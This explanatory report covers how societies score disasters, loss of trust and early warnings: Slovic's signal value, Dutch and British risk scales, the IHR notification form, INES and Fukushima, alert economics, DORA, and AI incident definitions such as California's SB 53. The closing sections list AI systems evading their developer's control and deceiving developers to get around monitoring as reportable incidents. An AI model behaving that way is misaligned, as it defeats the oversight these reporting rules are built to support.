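The psychologist Paul Slovic, who worked on the 1988 framework, argued in *Perception of risk* (1987) that well-intended safety policies may fail if regulators don't understand how people think about risk. His idea of "signal value" helps explain why some small accidents cause alarm. People react to the damage an accident did, but also to what they think it means for the future. A train wreck may kill many people without much wider disturbance, because the public thinks it understands trains. A minor accident at a nuclear reactor or a genetics laboratory can lead people to believe that nobody has the technology under control and that worse accidents will follow.

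This reaction can be quite rational. Suppose people are 90 percent confident that engineers have a new technology under control, in which case the chance of an accident is 1 percent a year. If engineers do not have it under control, the chance is 20 percent. Before any accident, the overall chance for the coming year is

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.029, or about 3 percent.

Then a small accident happens and hurts nobody. The probability that the technology is out of control rises from 10 percent to

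(0.1 × 0.20) / (0.1 × 0.20 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.69.

The chance of another accident in the next year is now 0.31 × 0.01 + 0.69 × 0.20 = 0.14, almost five times what it was before the accident. For trains, decades of records have already established the accident rate, so one more crash hardly changes the estimate.

The result depends heavily on what people believed beforehand. If they had been 99.9 percent confident in the engineers, the same accident would have raised the probability of lost control only to about 2 percent. Two groups can therefore reason correctly about the same event and still reach very different conclusions.

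An event can have high signal value even when there is no accident. Kasperson and colleagues list public disputes between scientists and the resignation of regulators on grounds of conscience, which suggests that managers are hiding something. They also list an official statement that a contaminant in the water supply poses a very low risk compared with other risks. The official presumably means to reassure people, but some will conclude that the authorities don't care about those who may be harmed.

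### Britain's "societal concerns"

*Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), published by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), divides public concerns about hazards into two kinds. Individual concerns are about how a hazard affects a person, their family and the things they value. Societal concerns are about hazards that, if the harm occurred, "could have adverse repercussions for the institutions responsible" for protecting people, such as Parliament or the government of the day.

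HSE gives nuclear power, railway travel and the genetic modification of organisms as typical examples of hazards that raise societal concerns. Such hazards often threaten many people at once or vulnerable groups such as children, and people find the danger hard to judge for themselves. Often one group bears the risk while another benefits. Bungee jumping doesn't normally raise these concerns, because the jumpers choose the risk and any harm falls on individuals.

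HSE warns that after such an event the public may lose trust in the company, the regulator and the government, even if the precautions were very good and the event was extremely unlikely. The casualty limits cover only one part of this, the risk of multiple deaths in a single accident. HSE gives no number for the rest and calls decisions about such hazards intensely political.

Kasperson and colleagues used a train wreck as an example of an accident with low signal value. HSE's view probably differed because it was writing after a period of public concern about railway safety in Britain, when another crash would have looked like part of a pattern. An assessor therefore can't judge an accident's signal value from the type of technology alone.

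HSE's definition is also awkward because it measures a hazard partly by the trouble it would cause for the people in charge. A scandal that brings down a minister is not necessarily a threat to society, and voters may be right to withdraw their trust. HSE's *Taking account of societal concerns about risk* points out that society consists of diverse groups whose concerns often conflict, so there may be no single "public" whose trust an official could measure.

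HSE still uses the concept. It requires companies to get its consent before they carry out certain potentially high-risk activities of societal concern. In June 2025, HSE was moving the 2001 framework to its website and did not intend to change the principles.

### The Dutch score for fear, anger and distrust

Dutch analysts have developed a procedure for scoring public reaction. The 2012 guide to their national risk assessment, *Working with scenarios, risk assessment and capabilities*, includes a criterion for social and psychological impact. This criterion covers negative emotions in the whole population, including people who only follow the event through the media. Lasting psychological disorders count as illness under a different criterion.

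Analysts begin with nine conditions that tend to produce fear or anger. They rate each as "none", "limited", "average" or "substantial", or mark it as irrelevant. The ratings below are for an invented case in which a faulty update stops card payments across the country for four days.

| Category | Condition | Rating in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Uncertainty about the nature or cause of the risk | Average |
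| Perception | Uncertainty about the danger and who is exposed | Limited |
| Perception | Unnatural cause, especially malice | Limited |
| Perception | Disproportionate harm to vulnerable or specific groups | Limited |
| Trust | Blame on companies or authorities for letting it happen | Substantial |
| Trust | Loss of trust in how they manage it and inform the public | Average |
| Trust | Loss of trust in the emergency services | None |
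| Ability to act | Not knowing how to help oneself | Limited |
| Ability to act | Being unable to help oneself | Limited |

A category counts as significant if at least one of its conditions is rated "substantial". It also counts if at least half of its conditions are rated "limited" or "average" and at least one of them is "average". In the example, perception and trust are significant, but ability to act is not.

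The analysts then grade the overall intensity. It is "low" if no condition reaches "average". If two or three categories are significant, it is "high" only if each of them has at least one "substantial" rating. If only one category is significant, all of its ratings must be "substantial" for the intensity to be "high". The payment failure meets neither the "low" nor the "high" criteria, so its intensity is "average". The class on the A-to-E scale depends on this grade and on the number of significant categories.

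The analysts consider visible unrest only at the end, to correct the score. They weaken the score if fewer than 10,000 people show negative emotions for a week at most, and strengthen it if more than a million do so for at least a week in places that include two or more large cities. They normally look at no more than one month after each event, because behaviour becomes increasingly hard to attribute to the event after that.

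This design lets analysts score a scenario before anybody has protested, which planners need. But it relies on experts to guess how the public would feel, and a single guess can change the result. If investigators found that a saboteur had stopped the card payments, the analysts would probably raise "unnatural cause" to "substantial". Both significant categories would then contain a "substantial" rating, and the grade would rise from "average" to "high", even though the same shops had been unable to take cards for four days in either case.

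The guide also counts distrust under its separate criterion for the democratic system if a substantial share of the population loses trust in political representatives, public order or the courts. That criterion covers only structural damage on a national scale, but a serious enough scandal could still raise both scores.

The British register has a simpler criterion. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023) describes a behavioural dimension that covers "changes in individuals' behaviour or levels of public outrage". Officials score it from 0 to 5 by the scope, scale and duration of the harm. The published examples for each score omit this dimension, so an outsider can't tell how much outrage scores a 3. The criterion also combines behaviour change and outrage, which may not occur together. Patients might quietly stop using a hospital after a data leak, while thousands of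 angry customers might keep using their phone company because they have no alternative.

The American definition of a catastrophic incident mentions severe effects on "national morale" but offers no measure of morale.

### Measuring a loss of trust

An assessor can go beyond an expert's guess by collecting evidence of what people think and what they do, though either kind can be misleading.

| Evidence | What it can show | Main problem |
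|---|---|---|
| Repeated surveys | Change in stated trust | Useless without a figure from before the event |
| Avoidance of a service | Distrust strong enough to change habits | People may stay away because the service is closed |
| Withdrawals of money | Fear about a bank or payment system | People may simply need cash |
| Compliance with official advice | Whether the authorities can still direct a response | People may be unable to comply |

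If cash withdrawals tripled during the four-day payment failure, most of the increase would probably come from people who needed cash to buy food, so the assessor could learn little about trust from it. If withdrawals were still double the normal level two weeks after cards started working again, distrust would be a much more likely explanation.

Surveys from before and after an accident are hard to get because nobody knows when to run the first one. *Chernobyl's Effects on the Perceived Risks of Nuclear Power* (McDaniels, 1988) compared two small surveys of risk perception, taken just before and just after the Chernobyl accident of April 1986. Dread of nuclear power increased, as Slovic's work would suggest, and so did people's perceived knowledge of the risk, but its perceived severity decreased. A survey that asked only about dread would have made the change in public opinion seem simpler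 and more alarming.

McDaniels measured perceived risk, which is related to trust but different from it, since someone can dread nuclear power and still trust the regulator to keep it safe. The two surveys were also too close to the accident to show how long the change lasted. To measure a loss of trust, researchers would need to ask people about a named institution before the event, soon after it and again some months later. The fall in Vacherin consumption is stronger evidence of behaviour than any opinion poll, but it shows what people thought of the cheese, not whether they still trusted the Swiss food authorities.

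The size of the survey matters a great deal. Suppose 60 percent of people trust the banking regulator before an accident and 54 percent do so afterwards, with 1,000 different people in each random sample. The 95 percent margin of error on the change is

1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 1,000 + 0.54 × 0.46 / 1,000) = 0.043, or 4.3 percentage points.

The fall of 6 points is larger than that margin, so it is probably real. With 100 people in each sample, the margin would be almost 14 points, and the assessor could conclude very little from the same result. Interviewing the same people both times usually reduces the margin, because people who trusted the regulator before the accident are more likely to trust it afterwards.

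### Should outrage count?

If outrage raises an event's score, anyone who can produce outrage can raise the score. The Dutch guide treats angry posts on social media and mass e-mails as signs of unrest, and a few people with thousands of fake accounts could produce both. An analyst therefore has to count people instead of messages, which is harder. A government can also lower the score by keeping an accident quiet.

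Journalists affect the score even when nobody is trying to manipulate it. *Society and Technological Risks*, an encyclopedia article on the sociology of risk, explains that newspapers and television favour dramatic or violent events, partly because they are easier to cover before a deadline. The public then tends to overestimate these dangers and underestimate ordinary ones such as asthma. A test based on public reaction would reproduce this bias and give too little weight to people whose suffering goes unreported.

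High public trust does not mean that people are safe. Before the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, hardly any of the main parties worried about a catastrophe at the plant, and the poor people who lived beside it seem to have accepted official assurances. A survey taken there in 1983 might therefore have found fairly high trust.

Panic is rare in disasters, so there is less reason to fear that a trust test rewards it. The encyclopedia article draws on a review of scores of natural and technological disasters, which found very few cases of people fleeing uncontrollably at the expense of others. People usually felt terror, then paused in stunned reflection, then acted in a fairly orderly way, for example by evacuating. Officials who withhold bad news to prevent panic are therefore guarding against a rare reaction, and they may lose the public's trust when the news comes out.

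The main argument for counting trust is that some systems work only while people trust them. Banks are the clearest case. Suppose one owes its depositors €100 million and has €10 million in cash and €95 million in sound loans. Its assets exceed its debts by €5 million, so it is solvent. But if it has to sell loans quickly, it gets only 80 cents per euro of their value.

| Withdrawals (€ million) | Loans sold (€ million) | Loans left (€ million) | Deposits left (€ million) |
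|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 95 | 90 |
| 30 | 25 | 70 | 70 |
| 50 | 50 | 45 | 50 |

Once depositors have withdrawn more than €30 million, the bank owes more than it owns. The loss of trust caused the failure, not any fault in the bank's loans or computers. A depositor who expected others to withdraw would have been sensible to withdraw first. It is less clear how often such withdrawals bring down sound banks in practice, since Kaufman and Scott found little evidence of this in the United States before 2003. Deposit insurance and emergency loans from the central bank exist largely to prevent it.

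Public health depends on trust in a similar way, because a quarantine works only if most people follow it. In its study of past crises, *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) reports that low public trust and misinformation led people to resist emergency measures during the COVID-19 pandemic.

Some institutions can keep working without the public's trust. A water company can still pump safe water to customers who despise the company. But if they stop drinking the water, or stop believing its warnings of real contamination, their distrust has become a public health problem. An assessor can therefore count distrust as harm when it changes behaviour enough to stop a system from working. Anger that doesn't have this effect is still worth recording, because it may be an early sign of such a change or a justified complaint about the direct harm.

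### Framing an incident as a crisis

Public reaction also depends on how leaders describe an event. In a March 2026 paper published by the London policy institute Chatham House, Wilkinson and colleagues argue that framing helps determine whether people see an incident as an isolated failure or as a larger threat that calls for an exceptional response. In Britain, policymakers framed COVID-19 as a security threat, which let them use otherwise unavailable resources.

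The evidence for this claim is fairly thin. It comes from desk research, interviews and three main case studies: the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017 and the pandemic. Chatham House lists framing as only one of four factors that decide whether a crisis leads to lasting reform, along with legitimate authority, existing channels for coordination and aligned incentives. The pandemic shows how little framing can achieve without the others. Almost everyone agreed that it was a catastrophe, but governments still failed to coordinate their responses.

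Wilkinson and colleagues also think that binding international rules on AI may become possible only after a serious AI incident, and they advise officials to prepare ways of framing one that build public support without causing panic or spreading misinformation. That may be good advice for a government that wants reform. But if officials choose a frame to win support and then cite the resulting public concern as evidence of how serious the incident was, that evidence partly reflects their own publicity. An assessor can limit this problem by recording survey answers, withdrawals and compliance from both before and after the first ministerial statement.

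## Judging early, and counting small harms that add up

The tests for harm, capacity, spread and trust all depend on having something to measure. In the first days of an epidemic or a reactor accident, there may be little more than a few odd laboratory results or a gauge that has stopped responding. Other harms never appear as a single event because they reach many people in small amounts over years. Health officials, nuclear regulators and financial supervisors have written rules for such cases, and people who design incident rules for AI have started to borrow them.

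### Four questions about an outbreak

Under the International Health Regulations, a country must tell the WHO about any event that may become a public health emergency of international concern. A "pandemic emergency" is a more serious class of these emergencies. National officials use a form in Annex 2, which member states last amended in 2024, to decide whether to report an event. The amended text took effect on 19 September 2025, according to WHO.

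The form in WHO's *International Health Regulations (2005)* (2005) begins with four diseases that a country must report whatever the circumstances: smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, human influenza of a new subtype, and SARS. Officials must always work through four questions for a second list of diseases, which includes cholera, yellow fever and Ebola, and for any other event of potential international concern, even if nobody knows the cause. The 2024 amendments added a specific mention of clusters of severe respiratory disease with an unknown or novel cause, which is how COVID-19 first appeared.

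1. Is the impact on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If any two or more answers are yes, the country must notify the WHO. Otherwise, officials wait and reassess when they learn more.

Suppose a hospital has six patients with severe pneumonia that no laboratory can identify, and one of them flew in from abroad two weeks ago. The unknown agent makes the event unusual, and the recent flight points to a risk of international spread. The country has to notify, although nobody has died. Officials can also answer yes to the first question very early, because an event counts as serious under the guidance if it could have a high impact or if the country needs outside help to control it. Inquiries from foreign officials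 or the international media are enough for a yes to the fourth question.

Countries must be able to assess urgent reports within 48 hours, and *Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations (2005)* gives them another 24 hours to notify WHO. WHO's Director-General decides later whether to declare an emergency, after hearing a committee of experts, so a country can report a suspicion without having to prove it.

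Some arithmetic helps explain why a form might require two yes answers rather than one or four. Suppose officials wrongly answer yes to each question 10 percent of the time when an event is harmless. When it is dangerous and all four answers should be yes, they get each one right 70 percent of the time, because the evidence is still thin. If the errors are independent, the results are as follows.

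| Yes answers required | Harmless events notified | Dangerous events notified |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 99% |
| 2 | 5% | 92% |
| 3 | 0.4% | 65% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 24% |

On these invented figures, requiring two yes answers removes most false alarms and misses few real ones. In practice, though, errors are seldom independent. A frightening rumour can push all four answers towards yes, and a government that fears for its tourist season may answer no to everything, which no scoring rule can do much to correct.

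### Rating safeguards that failed without causing harm

Nuclear regulators also rate events in which nobody was harmed. In 1990 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's nuclear agency convened experts to design a scale for telling the public how serious an event is. The IAEA's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009) describes seven levels, each roughly ten times as severe as the one below. Levels 1 to 3 are "incidents" and Levels 4 to 7 are "accidents". A single death from radiation puts an event at Level 4. Three Mile Island is rated Level 5 and Chernobyl Level 7.

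Raters look at three areas and use the highest result:

- harm to people and the environment;
- damage to the barriers and controls inside a facility, such as a melted reactor core;
- damage to "defence in depth", the layers of equipment and procedures that are supposed to prevent an accident or limit it.

The last of these lets them rate a near miss. If a plant's backup cooling is out of order for a week when nobody needs it, no radiation escapes, but the plant has lost a layer of protection. Raters consider the worst consequences that could have followed and how well the remaining safety provisions would have worked. They also consider aggravating factors, such as several failures with a common cause or a poor safety culture. Level 1 consists entirely of weakened safeguards. Such events can go no higher than Level 3, which is below any accident that released a lot of radiation.

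The manual also warns against judging an accident only by the radiation doses people received, because an efficient evacuation can keep doses low even when the accident is severe. In other fields, a low casualty count may likewise mean that the danger was small or that the response was good.

The scale excludes military events and deliberate attacks, and it does not count a worker's death from a fall at a nuclear plant. It is a tool for communication, and the 2011 Fukushima accident shows why it would work poorly as an alarm.

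### Fukushima's rating

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out nearly all power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. According to the Government of Japan's *The Accident at TEPCO's Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations* (slides, June 2011), the fuel in Unit 1 was exposed by about 5 p.m. on the day of the earthquake and then began to melt, and the same happened in Unit 3 on 13 March and in Unit 2 on 14 March.

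On 18 March 2011 the Japanese authorities rated the core damage in each of the three units at Fukushima at Level 5. On 12 April they replaced those ratings with a single Level 7 for all three, according to the IAEA's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Update Log* (2011). The plant had not suddenly got worse, and Physics Today's *Japan raises nuclear crisis level to 7* (2011) attributes the change to new data on how much radiation had escaped.

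An event reaches Level 7 if the release is equivalent to more than several tens of thousands of terabecquerels of iodine-131. (A terabecquerel is a unit of radioactivity.) To add caesium to iodine, the regulator counted each unit of caesium-137 as about 40 units of iodine. METI's *INES (the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale) Rating on the Events* (2011), a statement from the ministry that housed the regulator, gives the figures:

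130,000 + 40 × 6,100 ≈ 370,000 terabecquerels.

A second Japanese body used environmental measurements to estimate a release of 630,000 terabecquerels. Both estimates were so far above the threshold that even a large error would not have changed the level. By the same conversion, the regulator's revised figures from May come to about 760,000, twice its April estimate, but the rating was already at the maximum. Chernobyl released about 5.2 million terabecquerels and has the same rating, so the top level covers accidents that differ at least sevenfold in size.

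Merging the three units accounts for little of the increase. If each level is ten times as severe as the one below, three Level 5 events together make about Level 5.5, because log₁₀ 3 is 0.48. The rating rose mainly because raters could now score the release to the environment. They had based the March ratings on damage inside the reactors.

The Level 7 rating came 32 days after the first core began to melt, but the evacuation did not depend on it. Between 12 and 15 March the government set up a 20-kilometre evacuation zone, where about 78,000 people lived. On 11 April it announced further evacuations in places where people might otherwise receive more than 20 millisieverts of radiation over a year. That criterion uses a *projected* dose, so officials could act before anyone had received it. An assessor who has only a severity rating in the first week should treat it as a minimum and record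 the evidence for it. The Japanese authorities called both their ratings provisional.

### The cost of waiting

Acting early costs money, and most early warnings turn out to be wrong. A simple rule compares the two costs. Suppose a public alert costs £10 million in cancelled journeys, overtime and lost trade, and would avert a loss of £2 billion if the danger is real. Let p be the chance that it is real. The alert saves p × £2 billion on average, so it pays if

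p × 2,000 > 10, which means p > 0.005, or 0.5 percent.

An official who is 99 percent sure that nothing is wrong should therefore issue the alert. When the chance that something is wrong is exactly 0.5 percent, 199 of every 200 alerts will be false alarms. Together, the 200 alerts will cost £2 billion, as much as the one loss they avert.

The rule assumes that the alert prevents the whole loss. If it would prevent only a quarter of the loss, the threshold rises to 10 / 500, or 2 percent.

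The rule also leaves out waiting for better evidence, which officials can often do. Suppose a laboratory test will settle the matter in two days, but by then an alert would avert only half the loss. Alerting now is worth 2,000p − 10, in millions of pounds. Waiting is worth p × (1,000 − 10), because officials will pay for the alert only if the test is positive.

| Chance that the danger is real | Value of alerting now | Value of waiting for the test |
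|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | £2 million | £5.9 million |
| 1% | £10 million | £9.9 million |
| 2% | £30 million | £19.8 million |

Between 0.5 percent and about 1 percent, an alert is better than doing nothing, but waiting for the test is better still. Above that, the harm from waiting two days outweighs the benefit of the test.

The cost of alarm fatigue is harder to estimate. People who have experienced several false alarms are less likely to act on the next alarm. Suppose each false alarm lowers the share of people who respond by one percentage point, and officials expect one real £2 billion emergency in the coming years. A false alarm then costs £20 million in future losses, on top of the £10 million for the alert itself. The condition becomes 2,000p > 10 + 20(1 − p), and the threshold triples to about 1.5 percent. Nobody knows the size of this effect in advance, so the figure only illustrates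 how much it can matter.

The rule also leaves out that the people burdened by an alert are often not the people it protects, and that an evacuation can itself kill frail patients. For a new technology, p may be little more than a guess, and few officials could tell 0.3 percent from 0.8 percent. The rule is therefore most useful when the estimate is far from the threshold.

Making the first warning cheap avoids some of this. If a confidential message to a regulator costs £10,000 and leads to the same protection when the danger is real, it is worth sending even when the chance of danger is only one in 200,000. The health regulations also try to limit the harm to a country that gives a warning. If another government imposes an extra health measure that refuses entry to travellers or goods, or delays them by more than 24 hours, it has to tell the WHO why within 48 hours and review the measure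 within three months. These rules can't stop tourists from choosing to cancel their trips.

### Whether AI precursors should count as incidents

Early warnings are useful only if someone is required to report them. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, argues that an American system for reporting AI incidents should cover precursors, which are events that could have led to severe harm but haven't yet. Ortega argues largely by analogy with other dangerous fields. In 2024 an American nuclear utility had to notify its regulator because a secondary containment facility had been out of operation for eight hours, although there was no sign of an imminent meltdown. Laboratories must report an organism that escapes containment even if nobody comes close to falling ill, and airlines must report a fire in flight even if everyone lands safely.

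Under Ortega's proposal, an AI company would write a "national security case" before releasing one of the most capable systems. This is a structured argument, backed by test results, that the system does not pose an unacceptable threat. One claim might be that the system cannot help an amateur attack a power grid. Any event that weakens a claim in the document would count as an incident, which the company would have to report within 24 hours. If staff found a user getting step-by-step help with an attack on a substation, they would have to report it without first working out whether a blackout was likely.

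The OECD also has a separate category, *hazards*, for events that "could plausibly lead" to harm. Perset and Aranda include near misses in this category, along with risks that arise from a system's design or training. A *serious hazard* is one that could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster.

Ortega objects that "could plausibly lead" gives a company no clear procedure. Suppose the company's staff learn that someone will use its system to flood a water plant's computers with traffic. If no expert on water systems is on duty, they may be unable to say whether a national threat is plausible. This is a fair criticism of the wording as a legal trigger, but Perset and Aranda were writing definitions for a common reporting framework and left each jurisdiction to decide which hazards to cover.

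The proposal has gaps, several of which Ortega admits. A company can reduce its reporting by making fewer claims, so a government agency might have to review each document before release. There is also no standard yet for how much evidence "weakens" a claim. A strict reading could leave the agency with too many trivial reports, while a loose one could let a company explain away almost anything.

Gomez and colleagues would escalate an incident before it causes harm only if three conditions hold: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the danger and its results. Requiring that harm be likely is much stricter than the cost rule, which can justify acting on a 0.5 percent chance. This stricter standard makes sense for a call to international action, but a confidential report to a national regulator could reasonably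 rely on far weaker evidence.

Whether the law requires anyone to report a precursor matters more than whether it calls the precursor an "incident" or a "hazard". Separate names do make statistics clearer, since a rise in reported hazards may only mean that companies are looking harder. The nuclear scale instead covers both weakened safeguards and actual releases, but caps weakened safeguards at Level 3.

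### Adding up incidents that share a cause

A run of small failures may also be a precursor, and may do serious damage before anyone notices a pattern. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers banks, insurers and other financial firms, has a rule for such runs.

According to Gomez and colleagues, DORA's detailed rules set thresholds of more than 10 percent of users or more than 100,000 clients affected, a duration of more than 24 hours, at least two member states affected, and a cost above €100,000. As a general rule, an incident is "major" if it affects critical services and crosses at least two of the thresholds. A successful malicious intrusion into a firm's systems can qualify without crossing a second threshold. Firms must report major incidents to their supervisor.

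They also have to add up recurring incidents. Failures with the same apparent root cause count as one major incident if they happen at least twice within six months and would together meet the criteria. For example, if a faulty link to a supplier stops a large bank's payments for 90 minutes three times in one spring, the bank has to assess the three outages together.

| | Clients affected | Cost | Result |
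|---|---|---|---|
| Each failure | 40,000 | €40,000 | Crosses neither threshold |
| All three together | 120,000 | €120,000 | Crosses both |

The bank would have to report the three failures as one major incident, although it would not have had to report any of them alone. The table is based on the assumption that each failure hit different clients. If the same 40,000 people lost service every time, the number of clients affected has arguably not grown, though the repeated failures may have made those people angrier.

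The rule only works if somebody identifies the cause. A bank that blames one failure on the network and the next on staff won't count them together, even if they share a cause. Firms also count only their own incidents. If one supplier's fault causes a single small failure at each of 500 banks, no bank has a recurring incident and possibly none has a major one. This kind of case matters most for a threat to society, and to detect it a supervisor would have to collect the minor reports and look for a common supplier.

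The OECD's definition of a serious AI incident also covers smaller incidents that build up into a serious one. Perset and Aranda explain that this is partly why they wrote "event, circumstance or series of events". They set no time limit and do not require a common cause, so two assessors could disagree widely about which incidents belong in a series. DORA's limits are arbitrary, but they stop assessors from defining a series so broadly that nearly any technology would count as a serious incident.

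### Alarms for a harm that never stops

Adding up incidents works only when they can be told apart. An ongoing harm, such as psychological harm among a chatbot's users, has no clear start or end. An alarm that goes off whenever such a harm is present would never stop, so people would learn to ignore it.

Card fraud happens every day, so financial firms compare losses with a normal level and escalate only when the losses exceed a set tolerance. The Bank of England requires firms to set a related limit, the "impact tolerance", beyond which disruption to an important service becomes intolerable. Gomez and colleagues propose applying the same principle to AI, with escalation triggered by an abnormal change in how often a harm occurs, how severe it is or whom it affects.

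Suppose a regulator receives 400 reports of one kind of harm in a normal week. If the reports are independent, the count will vary by chance with a standard deviation of √400 = 20. An alarm set three standard deviations above normal goes off at 460 reports, and chance alone will trigger it about once in 14 years. An alarm set at two standard deviations, or 440 reports, will catch smaller rises but give a false alarm about once a year. A regulator that tracked 50 kinds of harm at the lower threshold would get roughly one false alarm a week.

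A slow rise can go undetected at either setting. If reports grow by 1 percent a week and the regulator defines "normal" as the average of the previous four weeks, each new count will be only about 2.5 percent above normal, or about ten reports at the start. The alarm will probably not go off all year, while the harm grows by 68 percent. The regulator needs a fixed limit, as well as one that moves with the average, to catch this.

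Setting a tolerance also means accepting whatever lies below it. If a harm was already terrible when measurement began, that level becomes the baseline, and the alarm will go off only if the harm gets worse. So somebody has to make a separate political decision about whether the normal level is acceptable, because statistics can't settle that.

The data hardly exist yet for AI. Gomez and colleagues want to agree on categories of harm first, then monitor continuously, and only then set tolerances. AI companies publish occasional snapshots that use different categories, so nobody can combine them into a baseline. The companies also hold most of the data on how people use their systems. If each company sets its own baseline, one with a high rate of harm will tolerate more harm than the others before raising an alarm.

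### Britain's acute and chronic risks

Britain's National Risk Register covers only *acute* risks, such as a flood or a terrorist attack. *Chronic* risks, such as climate change, antimicrobial resistance and the evolving impact of AI, are long-term challenges that gradually wear down the economy, security or way of life. The UK government assesses them in a separate Chronic Risks Analysis.

Many effects of AI build up slowly, so it is reasonable to classify AI as a chronic risk. But the register therefore treats AI mostly as something that makes other risks worse. For example, the 2026 guide says that AI can make cyberattacks faster and easier to launch. Officials responsible for an acute risk must show how chronic risks, including AI, contribute to it. Nobody has to write a reasonable worst-case scenario for an AI system that escapes its developer's control, because the register doesn't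 list that as a separate risk.

Mengesha and colleagues make this criticism in their August 2026 paper. They also argue that the assessment behind the register excludes new AI risks because of its two-year horizon and its likelihood floor. The official guide to the 2026 register supports only part of this. It sets a two-year period for malicious risks, such as cyberattacks, and a five-year period for all others. An AI accident expected in 2030 would therefore fall within the assessment period, but a deliberate attack with the same system that year would not.

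The guide does not mention a floor of one in 100,000 years, and its lowest likelihood band is "less than 0.2 percent". The sources Mengesha and colleagues cite on the subject include a 2018 article and a 2021 House of Lords report, so the floor may belong to an earlier version of the method. Even if it still applies, it is very low. A yearly chance of one in 100,000 is about 0.005 percent over five years, a fortieth of the lowest band's upper limit. Mengesha and colleagues themselves cite forecasts that put some AI risks well above the floor.

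Their criticism of requiring any likelihood estimate is stronger. A risk can be left out of the register because nobody will estimate its likelihood, even if there is no formal minimum.

The British system has a partial answer. The government says it prepares for consequences that many emergencies share, such as the loss of essential services, whatever the cause. A hospital needs the same generators whether a storm or an AI system has cut its power. Such preparation helps much less when responders have to deal with the cause itself, for instance by finding and shutting down the computers running a stolen model. Britain also has a National Capabilities Assessment, which in 2026 tested 23 kinds of emergency response across government. Mengesha and colleagues call it the only current way for Britain to prepare for a sudden AI crisis, and note that no body is responsible for working out which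 capabilities an AI crisis would require.

### Whether many small disruptions can threaten a society

If AI can gradually wear down a country's security or way of life, it might threaten society without causing a disaster. On this view, a long run of frauds, outages and bad automated decisions could do as much damage as one major failure, even though none of them would cross a threshold on its own.

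A large total of small harms is not enough to show a threat to society. Road crashes kill about 1,600 people a year in Great Britain. If those deaths happened in a single event, the toll would get the highest score in the National Risk Register. Spread over a year, they are still terrible, but hospitals, courts and banks keep working as usual. The argument about AI therefore also needs a reason to think that small disruptions leave society less able to handle the next one.

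Limited repair capacity could be that reason. The region's 30 repair teams can each restart two pumping stations a day, or 60 in total, so they can handle 55 faults a day indefinitely. At 66 a day, six faults are left over every evening. After 90 days the backlog is 540 stations, more than the 400 that the faulty update stopped at once, even though no single day looked like an emergency. Something similar could happen to fraud investigators, court staff or doctors if AI systems produced cases faster than people could deal with them. Distrust can build up in the same way if people experience another failure before they have recovered from the last.

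The best objection to the argument is that societies also adapt. Three more repair teams would stop that backlog from growing. Engineers learn what to fix from small failures, and a country that deals with minor outages every month may be better prepared for a big one than one that has never had any. Defenders can use AI as well, to find faults or screen out fraud. Accumulation becomes dangerous if disruptions grow faster than the capacity to deal with them, and there is little data on either rate.

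That makes the claim hard to test with incident reports, which record one failure at a time. Repair times and backlogs are better evidence. If hospitals take a day to recover from a minor software failure, and a year later take three days to recover from a similar one, their reserves are shrinking, even though neither failure would appear in any national register.

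## AI definitions that count casualties and damage

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on the most capable AI models, and all three laws define a catastrophe by the size of a single event. The definitions cover an AI-assisted attack that seriously injures 51 people, but not a slow decline in a country's ability to repair things. Congress has set its threshold at harm to civilisation, the Chinese authorities use four levels of severity, and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, has proposed a scale in dollars.

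### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained using more than 10²⁶ calculations, and puts the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a plan for managing "catastrophic risk".

The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an archive of AI laws. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that such a model will play a substantial part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing "damage to, or loss of, property" worth over $1 billion. The harm has to arise "from a single incident" in which the model does one of these things:

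- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition leaves out information that people can already find in much the same form from a source other than such a model. It also leaves out lawful activity by the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A separate clause excludes any fall in the value of equity, such as company shares.

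*SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, explains that the definition targets marginal risk, meaning danger beyond what older tools already pose. A search engine can point someone to papers on deadly pathogens, but a frontier model might combine the findings and guide that person through making a pathogen. For the same reason, the list of pathways omits failures that ordinary software could also cause. If engineers approved a faulty update written by a frontier model and hospitals across the country lost their records, none of the pathways would clearly apply, however many patients died.

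The thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion in damage equate one casualty with $20 million, several times the €5 million per death in the Dutch scale. A serious injury also counts the same as a death. Both thresholds are low by the standards of national risk assessments. Fifty-one deaths would fall in class B on the Dutch scale, below the level at which ANV considers society disrupted, and would score 3 out of 5 in the British register. The American economy produces $1 billion of output, the same amount as the damage threshold, in under 20 minutes.

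The definition does not include a test of whether a community can cope with the harm. The legal result of 51 serious injuries is the same in Los Angeles, which could probably treat them without outside help, as in a rural county, which could not. Spread matters only if it adds to the total for a single incident. The definition also omits trust, and its equity clause excludes one of the few measures that could have reflected a loss of confidence, since share prices often fall well before anything physical breaks.

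### What a developer has to report

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event qualify:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
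2. A catastrophic risk materialises and harm results.
3. A loss of control over a model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

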